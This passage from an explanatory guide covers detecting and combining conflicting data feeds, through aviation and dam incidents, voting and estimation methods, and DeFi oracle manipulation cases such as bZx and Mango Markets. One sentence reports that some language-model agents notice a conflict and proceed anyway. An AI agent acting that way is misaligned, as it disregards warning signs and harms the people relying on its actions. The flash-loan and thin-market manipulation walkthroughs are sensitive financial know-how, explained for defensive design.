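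The computers also needed a safe value to use during that second. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new average from those units without checking it against the median or applying their usual limit on how fast the value could change.

From simulations, Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down:

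1. Unit 1 sent a spike of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°. The computers held 2.3°.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. Another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged 50.6° and 2.3° and obtained about 26°.
4. An angle that high would mean a stall, so the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° in the nose-down direction.

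The captain pulled back on the stick, but this could have no effect until about 1.8 seconds after the command began. The nose dropped to 8.4° below level, and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, less severe pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

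A plausibility limit on each unit's reading might have prevented this. The computers had a permitted range, from −10° to +30°, and switched off the stall protection outside it. But they applied the range to the combined value, and averaging had turned an implausible 50.6° into an acceptable 26°. After the first pitch-down, the computer in charge detected a mismatch in the elevator's position and gave up control of the elevators. The backup computer that eventually replaced it used the same method for angle of attack and commanded the second pitch-down.

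Airbus changed the method and added the 1.2-second hold after a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, when both sensors on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to accept a new one. In its safety assessment, Airbus considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the design could cope with them. It had seen spikes on many flights, but only a few at a time. Nobody identified the possibility of repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB later advised designers to examine how different inputs affect a system in each mode, and particularly when it changes modes.

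Normal service was unlikely to reveal the gap. A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours without another such pitch-down, and this model of air data unit has only three known failures of this kind in 128 million hours. One of those failures, in 2006, involved the same unit that later failed on Qantas 72. Maintenance staff had tested it on the ground, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. A unit with an intermittent fault can easily pass a test while the fault isn't occurring, so a record of past alarms may be more informative than one passed test.

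Airbus's redesign removed the 1.2-second hold and added comparisons between the units. It also checks whether any unit's angle is oscillating and, if so, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. This fixes a flaw in the one-second rule, which ignored how often a unit had gone wrong. Unit 1 sent dozens of spikes, but the rule never applied as long as each spike lasted less than a second. A count of bad readings over the past minute would have risen with every spike.

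### The A320 in October 2025

An A320 also pitched down without a crew command on 30 October 2025, but the suspected fault is in a different part of the system. JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American investigators' records. A notice from the French bureau BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

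Airbus (2025) announced a month later that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Daniels's *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) adds that Airbus found a recent ELAC software release susceptible to this corruption. Aviation authorities have been more cautious about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator, describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It still required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, because in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the change.

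On Qantas 72, a feed sent bad values and the computers failed to filter them out. If radiation corrupted data inside the A320's computer, even perfect tests on the incoming feeds could have missed it. Catching such an error requires a check on the computer's output, such as a separate calculation of where the elevator should be. The A330 has such a check, but it takes time to confirm a mismatch, and it did not prevent the pitch-downs on Qantas 72. The ATSB also considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the fault in unit 1, but had too little evidence to decide.

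### Drift that stays below the limit

Slow drift can escape all these tests because each reading differs little from the last. In December 2005, such drift contributed to the failure of the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up a mountain and later releases it to generate power. The pumps overfilled the reservoir, water ran over the wall, and the wall gave way. About four million cubic metres of water poured down the mountain and destroyed the home of a park superintendent, whose family survived.

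The reservoir's level sensors read too low because the pipes holding them had come loose and moved. Staff had noticed a discrepancy that autumn and lowered the level at which the pumps would stop, but the error grew larger than this margin. An upper limit on the reading could not help, because the reading stayed below it as the water went over the wall. Comparing the sensors was also a weak test, since they were all in the same loose pipes. The backup probes were too high to touch the water before it spilled over the lowest part of the wall.

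Predictions can hide drift too. If a controller predicts each reading from the one before, every prediction inherits the gauge's error and the residual stays near zero. A better prediction starts from something separate, such as the volume that the pumps have moved. The controller can then add up small residuals instead of judging each one alone. For a gauge that may be reading low, a standard rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is

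new total = the larger of 0 and (old total − r − 0.5)

A low reading has a negative residual, so it raises the total. The 0.5 keeps ordinary errors from building up, and the controller raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold such as 5. If the gauge reads low by one standard deviation, this rule takes about 10 readings on average to raise an alarm, while a three-sigma test takes about 44. False alarms are about as rare as with the three-sigma test. Both averages assume that successive errors are unrelated.

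### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 is bad, and a test flags 99% of bad readings and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are bad and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

Catching every bad reading would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. A second test with the same accuracy would raise it further if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, whereas running the first test again on the same data would add nothing. Of the 1,098 flagged readings, the second test would flag about 98 bad ones and 10 good ones, so about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real.

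Whether an alarm is likely to be real depends as much on the proportion of bad readings as on the test's accuracy, and that proportion can change suddenly. Once a unit has started to fail, as one did on Qantas 72, its next alarm is far more likely to be real than an alarm from a unit with no history of faults.

False alarms waste checks and can also distract whoever has to respond to them. In the two minutes before Qantas 72 first pitched down, the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes and 10 stall warnings, and the ATSB found that the many spurious messages during the flight created considerable work and distraction. Programs don't get alarm fatigue, but they can still respond badly, and some language-model agents notice a conflict and proceed anyway. If only 9% of alarms are real, an agent that permanently rejects a feed after each one will soon have no feeds left. It can instead run another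 test after a first alarm and reject only feeds that fail both tests or go wrong repeatedly.

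## Combining readings that conflict

After detecting a disagreement, an agent usually still needs a single number, or a yes or no, to act on. Every rule for combining the readings rests on assumptions about how many feeds are bad and whether their errors are correlated.

### Means and medians

The tank readings of 71%, 70% and 95% have a mean of 78.7% and a median, or middle reading, of 71%. The true level is probably near 70% or near 95%, so the mean is wrong in either case. The median is about right if gauge C has failed, but badly wrong if A and B share a blocked pipe.

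One bad feed can move the mean by any amount. With three feeds, each point of error in one of them moves the mean by a third of a point. If C read 950% because of a misplaced decimal point, the mean would be 363.7%, but the median would still be 71%. When two of three readings are good, the median never falls outside their range. If the bad reading is outside that range, the median is the good reading closer to it. If the bad reading is between the good ones, it becomes the median, but it is then close to the truth. On Qantas 72, the median of the three units' angles would have stayed near the true value during the spikes that distorted the average.

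When all three gauges work and their errors follow a bell curve, the median is slightly less precise than the mean, with a standard uncertainty of 0.67 points rather than 0.58. With only two feeds, the median equals the mean, so it offers no protection against a bad one. With more feeds, it can tolerate bad ones as long as they are fewer than half, so up to two out of five. Lufthansa 1829 was beyond that limit because two of its three sensors had frozen at nearly the same angle.

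### Voting on a shutdown

Many industrial safety systems only have to decide whether to shut something down, which engineers call a trip. Under one-out-of-two voting, either of two gauges can trip the system. Two-out-of-two voting requires both gauges to signal danger, and two-out-of-three requires at least two of three. Two-out-of-three voting is equivalent to comparing the median reading with the trip level, here 90%, because at least two of three readings are above that level exactly when the median is. This method would keep the valve open on the tank readings.

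Each rule has a standard formula for missed trips and another for needless ones. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) covers missed trips, using the rate λ at which a gauge fails unnoticed and the time τ between tests. By the same reasoning as for the Buncefield switch, a single gauge is out of action for a fraction λτ/2 of the time. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) covers needless trips, using the rate *s* at which one gauge gives a false signal and the time *r* a repair takes.

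The examples in the table assume that each gauge has one hidden failure per million hours, is tested once a year, and gives one false signal every ten years, which takes three days to repair.

| Rule | Chance of missing a danger | Example | Rate of needless trips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge | λτ/2 | 0.44% | *s* | Every 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 | 0.003% | 2*s* | Every 5 years |
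| Two-out-of-two | λτ | 0.88% | 2*s*²*r* | Every 6,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² | 0.008% | 6*s*²*r* | Every 2,000 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses a danger only if two gauges are dead. Each of the three possible pairs adds (λτ)²/3 to the probability of a miss. A needless trip requires any one of the three gauges to give a false signal and one of the other two to do the same before the first is repaired. This gives 3*s* × 2*sr*, or 6*s*²*r*. The rule is about three times as likely to miss a danger as one-out-of-two, but it almost eliminates needless trips.

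The figure of 2,000 years is not credible because the formulas assume that the gauges fail independently. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.1), needless trips under two-out-of-three voting occur about once a century. The chance of missing a danger rises from 0.008% to 0.05%, and shared causes account for about 87% of the new figure. One-out-of-two voting then misses almost as many dangers as two-out-of-three, so its main advantage largely disappears.

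Needless trips can also cause danger later. Ye points out that operators who stop trusting a safety system may bypass it, and that every restart is a chance for human error.

### Reporting a range

A combined reading can also be a range that shows how much doubt remains. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method in which each sensor supplies a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working. The designer chooses *f*, the largest number of the *n* sensors that might be wrong. The combined range runs from the lowest to the highest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the individual ranges. It must contain the true value, because at least *n* − *f* sensors are right and the true value lies in all of their ranges.

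Allowing each tank gauge two points either way gives 69–73% for A, 68–72% for B and 93–97% for C.

- If no gauge is wrong (*f* = 0), all three ranges should overlap. They don't, so at least one gauge is wrong.
- If at most one is wrong, the level is between 69% and 72%. C's range does not touch this one, so C must be the faulty gauge.
- If two may be wrong, the combined range is 68–97%. It includes levels from 73% to 93%, which none of the gauges supports, because the method always returns one unbroken range.

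The calculation cannot determine the value of *f*. Setting *f* = 1 assumes that the pipe is not blocked, and setting *f* = 2 gives a range so wide that the controller should probably act as if the tank were nearly full.

If fewer than half the sensors are faulty, the combined range is never wider than the widest range that any sensor reports. But a faulty sensor may report a very wide range. If C reported 0–100%, the combined range for *f* = 1 would be 68–73%, which is wider than the range from either working gauge. Marzullo shows that you need more than 3*f* sensors to guarantee a combined range no wider than some working sensor's, so tolerating one fault requires at least four.

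Designers also have to rewrite their safety rules to handle a range. "Open the relief valve if the pressure exceeds the maximum" is ambiguous when the range includes pressures above and below the maximum. Marzullo suggests opening the valve if any pressure in the range is too high, and accepting that it will sometimes open needlessly. But if a catalyst is safe to inject only above a minimum pressure, the agent should inject it only when every pressure in the range is above that minimum.

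### How many bad feeds a rule can survive

If half the feeds support one answer and half support another, there is no way to determine from the feeds alone which half is right. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a similar limit applies even when the sensors measure different things. The paper's estimator calculates the state of a system, such as the level and inflow of a tank, from a series of readings and a model of how the state changes. An attacker can replace the readings of some of the sensors with any values.

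Suppose two possible states would produce different readings on only 2*q* of the sensors. If the first state is real, *q* of those sensors could falsely report the second state's readings. If the second is real, the other *q* could falsely report the first state's readings. The estimator would receive identical data in both cases, so it could not tell which state was real. It can therefore withstand *q* attacked sensors only if any two states differ on more than 2*q* sensors over the series of readings. With *p* sensors, *q* must be less than *p*/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind can tolerate the maximum number of bad sensors, which is one out of three or four and two out of five or six.

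They assume a known linear model, no measurement noise and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. A real tank has noisy gauges and perhaps an undiscovered leak, so its limit could be lower. The best estimator searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data. This search is easy with three gauges, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A faster approximation exists, but it may withstand fewer attacks.

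The limit is stricter when several agents must act on the same value. A faulty gauge can send different readings to different controllers, and comparing them may not resolve the disagreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that agreement requires more than 3*f* participants, including the source of the reading, if *f* of them may be faulty.

A system with one gauge and two controllers, X and Y, shows why three are too few when any one of them may be faulty.

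1. The gauge works and sends "full" to both controllers. Y is faulty and tells X that it received "not full". X should use "full", because that is what the working gauge sent.
2. The gauge is faulty and sends "full" to X and "not full" to Y. Y works and truthfully tells X that it received "not full".

X receives the same two messages in both cases, so it must use "full" in both. By the same reasoning, Y must always use the value the gauge sent it. In case 2 that value is "not full", so the two working controllers act on different values. Larger groups have the same problem. If a method worked for 3*f* participants with *f* of them faulty, three computers could each simulate a third of the participants and tolerate one faulty computer among the three, which is impossible.

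Adding a third controller lets the system tolerate one fault. Each controller sends the reading it received to the other two, then takes the median of its three values. If the gauge is faulty, all three controllers still have the same set of values, so they get the same median. If one controller is faulty, the other two each have two correct copies of the reading, so their medians are correct. Tolerating *f* faults takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* limit, because Y can no longer misreport what the gauge sent.

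Agreement among computers doesn't make a reading correct, as Lamport and colleagues point out, since a broken gauge can send the same wrong level to every computer. A single controller that reads every gauge directly doesn't need this agreement and needs only a majority of good gauges. A price oracle that runs on several computers may need both enough working computers to agree on a price and enough good markets for that price to be right.

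### Giving better feeds more weight

Counting every feed equally wastes information if some are known to be better. For yes-or-no questions, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that the best rule is a weighted vote. A source that is right with probability *p* gets the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. The odds from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add. The proof assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they aren't, the agent adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total.

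Sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the best source says yes and the others say no, the agent should answer yes. The best source gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and dividing by 1.5 for each of the others leaves 4 to 1. A simple majority vote would be right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best source alone. But weak sources can still help. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A weighted vote raises the accuracy to 92.7%, because the three weaker sources break ties between the two strong ones, while a simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time.

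A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its "no" counts as evidence for "yes". Weighting sources by past accuracy doesn't protect against manipulation, because someone who gains control of the most accurate feed also gains its large weight.

Shared errors can reverse the result of a weighted vote. Suppose three sources have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. If they are independent, the two weaker sources can outvote the best one. But if one of the weaker sources copies the other, their two votes should count as one, and the best source wins. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three sources in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer, even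 though each source's accuracy is known exactly.

Shapley and Grofman describe an extreme case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. A two-to-one majority is then good evidence, but a unanimous vote must be wrong. They suggest putting related voters into groups, finding the best answer within each group, and then weighting each group as a single voter. For feeds, that means grouping those with a common supplier, pipe or original source before weighting them.

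### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An agent often has no record of how accurate its feeds are, because nobody has checked their past answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate error rates without the true answers, for medical records in which the patient's correct response was unavailable. It starts with a guess, such as the majority answer to each question, and repeats two steps until the results settle:

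1. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with the current best guesses.
2. Use those error rates to make better guesses about the true answers.

For three independent sources that answer yes or no, and are equally accurate on both, the result can be worked out by hand. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they agree in a fraction *a* of cases, then

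2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose source 1 agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and sources 2 and 3 agree with each other 52% of the time. The left side of the formula is then 0.16 for each pair that includes source 1 and 0.04 for the other pair. Multiplying the two 0.16s and dividing by 0.04 gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ is 0.9. The other two accuracies are both 0.6, so the agent can identify source 1 as the best source from the agreement rates alone.

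They also fit accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would make every source worse than a coin toss. To rule this out, the agent has to assume that the sources are mostly right.

The method fails when bad sources agree for a reason other than being right. If source 3 copies source 2, each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with source 1 in 58% of cases. But they now agree with each other every time, so the same calculation gives them an accuracy of 100% and source 1 an accuracy of only 58%. A weighted vote based on these figures would completely ignore source 1, the best source. In the experiment in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Dawid and Skene's method got every case wrong when three of four tools gave the same false answer.

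Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If each model had kept the same error rate but the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

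Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in the panel with the formula

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Neither accuracy weights nor Dawid and Skene's method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual result and the result expected if the models' errors were independent, even when the researcher supplied the correct answers. People disagree on many of the items, but item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap in this dataset.

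Balasubramanian and colleagues had more success by estimating the dependence between models as well as their accuracy, so that redundant agreement counts for less. Their method beat the standard ones at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. But it can only learn patterns that appear in the data, so if two feeds have never failed together, their records may not show that they share a pipe.

### Averaging over time

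An agent with only one price feed has no other feeds to vote with, but it can combine readings from different times. A time-weighted average price multiplies each price by how long it lasted, adds the results and divides by the length of the period. If a price triples for 1 minute in 30, the average is

(29 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.067

The average therefore rises by 6.7%, while a program reading the latest price would register a 200% rise. If a flash loan moves a price that returns to normal within the same transaction, the false price has almost no weight in the average because it lasts for almost no time.

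This is still a mean, so a large enough spike can change it substantially. A geometric average, which averages the logarithms of the prices, would rise by only 3.7% in the same example. The median price over the 30 minutes would not change. But none of these averages helps if the price stays false for the whole period.

Averaging also delays the response to real price changes. The borrower in the first section has 10 tokens worth $150 each and a $1,000 debt, and the loan can be liquidated once the lending program's price falls below $125. If the market price falls steadily from $150 to $75 over half an hour, a program using the current price would allow liquidation after 10 minutes, when the collateral is worth $1,250 and still covers the debt. A program using a 30-minute average would wait about 24 and a half minutes. By then the collateral is worth only about $888, and the lenders have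 lost money.

A shorter period reduces this delay but gives a brief spike more weight. With a 10-minute average, the program would allow liquidation after 15 minutes, when the collateral is worth $1,125. However, a price that triples for one minute would raise that average by 20%.

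## Recognising a manipulated price feed

Voting and averaging protect an agent against feeds that misreport what they measure, but not against a manipulator who moves the market itself, much as warming the air around a thermometer raises its reading. Each exchange then correctly reports its latest price and the oracle correctly combines those prices, but the lending program still receives a figure far from what the collateral would sell for.

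### How one trade can distort a price

Many blockchain exchanges are programs that hold a pool of two tokens and swap one for the other by formula. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pool with 10 ether (ETH) and 10 WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. The price is 1 ETH per WBTC. A trader who puts in 10 ETH can take out 5 WBTC, because 20 × 5 equals 10 × 10. The trader pays 2 ETH for each WBTC, and the pool's new price is 20 ÷ 5, or 4 ETH per WBTC.

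A lending program that reads the new price would value the trader's 5 WBTC at 20 ETH. Selling them back to the pool would return only the 10 ETH the trader put in, and selling them in a large market that still trades at the old price would return about 5 ETH. The price of 4 ETH per WBTC is accurate for the next very small trade, but it greatly overstates the value of a large holding. Traders call a market thin when a modest purchase can move its price this much.

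Such distortions usually disappear quickly because other traders buy WBTC where it is still cheap and sell it to the pool, which brings the pool's price back down. This is called arbitrage, and it leaves the first trader with WBTC they overpaid for. Moving a price therefore normally loses the trader money, unless they can use the false price somewhere else before arbitrage corrects it.

### Why a flash loan removes the need for capital

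A flash loan gives a manipulator the money to move a price and the time to exploit it. It relies on the atomicity of blockchain transactions, which means that the network either completes every step in a transaction or cancels them all.

1. The borrower writes a single transaction that takes the loan, makes some trades and repays the loan.
2. The network runs these steps in order, and nobody else can trade between them.
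3. If the repayment arrives, the results become permanent.
4. If it doesn't, the network cancels every step, including the loan itself. The borrower loses only the network fee.

The lender cannot lose money to a defaulting borrower, so it can offer its entire pool to a stranger without asking for collateral or checking credit. By September 2020 the lending program Aave had more than $1 billion available for flash loans, according to Qin and colleagues, and charged 0.09% interest. Designers could once assume that only a few rich traders could move a market by millions of dollars, but flash loans may let anyone who can pay the fees do it.

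Flash loans also remove the risk that arbitrage will correct the manipulated price before the attack is complete. Qin and colleagues compare an atomic transaction to a lock on every market it uses, since no other trader can respond until it ends.

Most flash loans have ordinary uses, so a program can't treat them all as attacks. Researchers found 5,616 on Aave between January and September 2020, mainly for arbitrage and for liquidating bad loans. In one transaction that July, a trader borrowed about 2 million USDC, a token worth a dollar, swapped it for another dollar token in one pool, and swapped it back in a different pool. The trader made about 16,000 USDC and narrowed a price gap between the pools.

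### bZx: two price sources that moved together

On 18 February 2020, a trader used a flash loan to exploit bZx, a program for lending and leveraged trading. bZx priced sUSD, a token designed to be worth one dollar, from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the transaction from the blockchain's records:

1. The trader borrowed 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of it on sUSD at Uniswap and Kyber. The price of sUSD there rose to about two and a half times its normal level.
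2. The trader bought more sUSD for 3,518 ETH from a third source, Synthetix, where the price had not moved.
3. The trader deposited all the sUSD, about 1.1 million, at bZx as collateral and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it.
4. The trader repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381 ETH, worth about $635,000. The network fee was $119.

bZx required collateral worth one and a half times the loan. The table shows what that rule permitted at the normal price and at the price bZx used.

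| | Normal price | Price bZx used |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one sUSD | About $1 | About $2.50 |
| Value of the collateral | 4,100 ETH | 10,100 ETH |
| Largest loan permitted | 2,700 ETH | 6,800 ETH |

bZx had two price sources, and it even used the one that valued the collateral slightly lower. This didn't help, because the trader had moved both. The two prices differed by only about 2%, so a test for disagreement between them would have found nothing unusual. They were independent in the sense that a software fault at one exchange would not affect the other. Against a buyer with 900 ETH to spend, they amounted to one feed.

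The rest of the market still valued sUSD at about a dollar. Because the token was designed to be worth a dollar, a plausibility limit could also have rejected a price of $2.50.

The lenders on bZx lost about 2,700 ETH. The trader gained roughly 319 ETH less than that, because distorting the feed meant overpaying by that amount at Uniswap and Kyber. For designers, the number of exchanges behind a price therefore matters less than whether moving the price on all of them would cost more than a false price could bring in.

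Three days earlier, a trader had taken about $350,000 through bZx in a different way. bZx borrowed ETH on the trader's behalf and exchanged it on Uniswap for WBTC at almost three times the normal price. This left the trader's account with more debt than assets. bZx had code to cancel such trades, but it did not run properly. A check of this kind tests the outcome of a trade, so it doesn't require knowing why the price was bad.

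### Harvest Finance and the loss figures

Harvest Finance, which pooled customers' tokens and invested them, lost $24 million on 26 October 2020. It valued customers' shares using an exchange rate between dollar tokens on another program. A trader used flash loans to shift that rate, bought underpriced shares and sold them back after the rate recovered. Harvest's check blocked transactions if the rate was more than 3% off, but each round stayed within the limit, and the trader repeated it many times. Like the one-second rule on Qantas 72, which tested each spike separately, the check did not count repeated events.

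*Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven incidents involving flash loans between October 2020 and April 2022, including Harvest, with losses totalling $647 million. That total is a poor measure of price manipulation. It includes the second-largest loss, $182 million at Beanstalk Farms, where the attacker used borrowed money to win a vote on how to spend the program's funds. The study also mentions flash loans that helped attackers exploit ordinary programming errors. The largest loss listed, $200 million at PancakeBunny, is doubtful, since other accounts put it at about $45 million.

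Counting flash loans also misses manipulation by people who use their own money. The best-documented case, Mango Markets, is of that kind.

### Mango Markets: no flash loan needed

On 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about half an hour to withdraw more than $100 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain. The court's opinion in *United States v. Eisenberg* describes how he did it.

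Eisenberg put about 5 million USDC into each of two Mango accounts and used them to take both sides of a large perpetual contract on MNGO, Mango's own token. A perpetual contract has no expiry date and pays the buyer if the token's price rises and the seller if it falls. Holding both sides normally achieves nothing, because one account's gain is the other's loss. If one account buys a contract on 100 tokens at $1 each and the price goes to $10, that account gains $900 and the other owes $900.

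Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. As the price rose, one account showed an enormous gain, which Mango accepted as collateral. The other account showed an equal loss, far more than it could pay. Eisenberg borrowed other customers' deposits against the gain and withdrew them. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving Mango with collateral worth much less than the loans. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement that Mango's token holders approved.

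A defence aimed only at flash loans would not have helped here, because the trades took place over many minutes and other traders were free to sell MNGO as its price rose. Averaging the price over time would have slowed the rise in Mango's price, and a cap on borrowing against MNGO would have limited the loss even at a false price.

Averaging the prices from the three exchanges did not help either, because MNGO was thinly traded on all of them. If a buyer triples the price on every exchange, the average and the median also triple. The exchanges had separate owners, computers and customers, which would have protected Mango against many faults, but a single buyer could still raise the price on all three.

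One of the exchanges noticed that its price had diverged from the others and froze Eisenberg's account, but only hours later, after the money had left Mango. That exchange could see which customer was buying, while Mango's oracle passed on a price without any record of who had produced it. Mango therefore lacked the evidence it most needed, like an agent that receives a sub-agent's summary without its source.

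### What the courts decided

The Eisenberg case shows how hard it can be to prosecute this kind of manipulation as fraud. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) discusses "open-market" manipulation, which a trader carries out through trading alone, without making a false statement. Prosecutors have sometimes argued that the trading itself implied something untrue.

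Prosecutors charged Eisenberg in January 2023. In 2024, after a ten-day trial in New York, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department said this was its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency.

On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts. He vacated the two commodities convictions because of venue, the requirement to hold a trial in a district where the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the prosecutors had not shown a sufficient link to their New York district. The venue ruling did not find the trading lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that it left the government to decide whether to prosecute those two charges again.

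The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had made a false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged users to repay. The prosecutors argued that by pressing "borrow", Eisenberg had implied that the collateral was valuable. The judge replied that Mango measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

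Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a filing of 22 December 2025 (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*), they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They point to the instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. In their view, Mango's software was no different from a bank's program for approving loans, and people could change or pause it, as they did after the withdrawals. Eisenberg maintains that his trading strategy was legal. The appeal was pending in early 2026, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

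A June 2026 US Supreme Court ruling may affect any new trial on the commodities charges. In *Abouammo v. United States*, the Court held that a charge of falsifying a document must be tried in the district where the falsification took place, even if its intended effects were elsewhere. In *Has SCOTUS Scrapped Local Feds’ Expansive View of Venue?*, Anello and Albert (2026) conclude that courts must now focus on the conduct that makes up an offence, though they expect little change for wire fraud. It is uncertain whether the Court's reasoning extends to commodities manipulation, but the ruling seems unlikely to make a second New York trial easier.

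### A lawful trade can still produce a bad price

A lending program decides within seconds whether selling the collateral would repay the loan. A criminal court decides whether a person broke a particular law, using evidence that prosecutors may take years to assemble. MNGO was not a sound basis for lending more than $100 million, despite the acquittal, and a conviction would not have brought the money back.

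As the judge reasoned, Mango measured its collateral at the current market price, so Eisenberg had no need to misstate it. But that price came from a brief rise in thin markets, and nobody could have sold the whole position anywhere near it. Mango was wrong to treat the latest price as the value of a very large holding.

A program can therefore reject a price without determining whether anyone committed a crime. It can estimate what the collateral would sell for, which in this section's first example would be 10 ETH for the 5 WBTC rather than 20. Even 10 ETH would be too high, because the trader's own money, still in the pool, would pay for the sale. The estimate is more useful if it also covers markets in which the borrower has not just traded.

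### USDe: a local price fall with no proven manipulator

A price can mislead in the same way even when nobody is known to have manipulated it. The company Ethena designed its token USDe to stay close to a dollar, backing it with cryptocurrency and using futures contracts to offset changes in the cryptocurrency's price. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and exchanges and lending programs closed more than $19 billion in leveraged positions within a day. USDe fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance, but it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere, and Ethena continued to redeem it.

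Many Binance customers had pledged USDe as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange. At $1 per USDe, a customer with 1,250 USDe, a $1,000 debt and a liquidation threshold of 0.9 would have a health factor of about 1.13, and the loan would be sound. At 65 cents, the health factor would be 0.73, and the exchange would sell the collateral even though it could still fetch about $1,250 elsewhere. Such sales push Binance's price down further, which can trigger more liquidations. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who had lost money on USDe and two other tokens.

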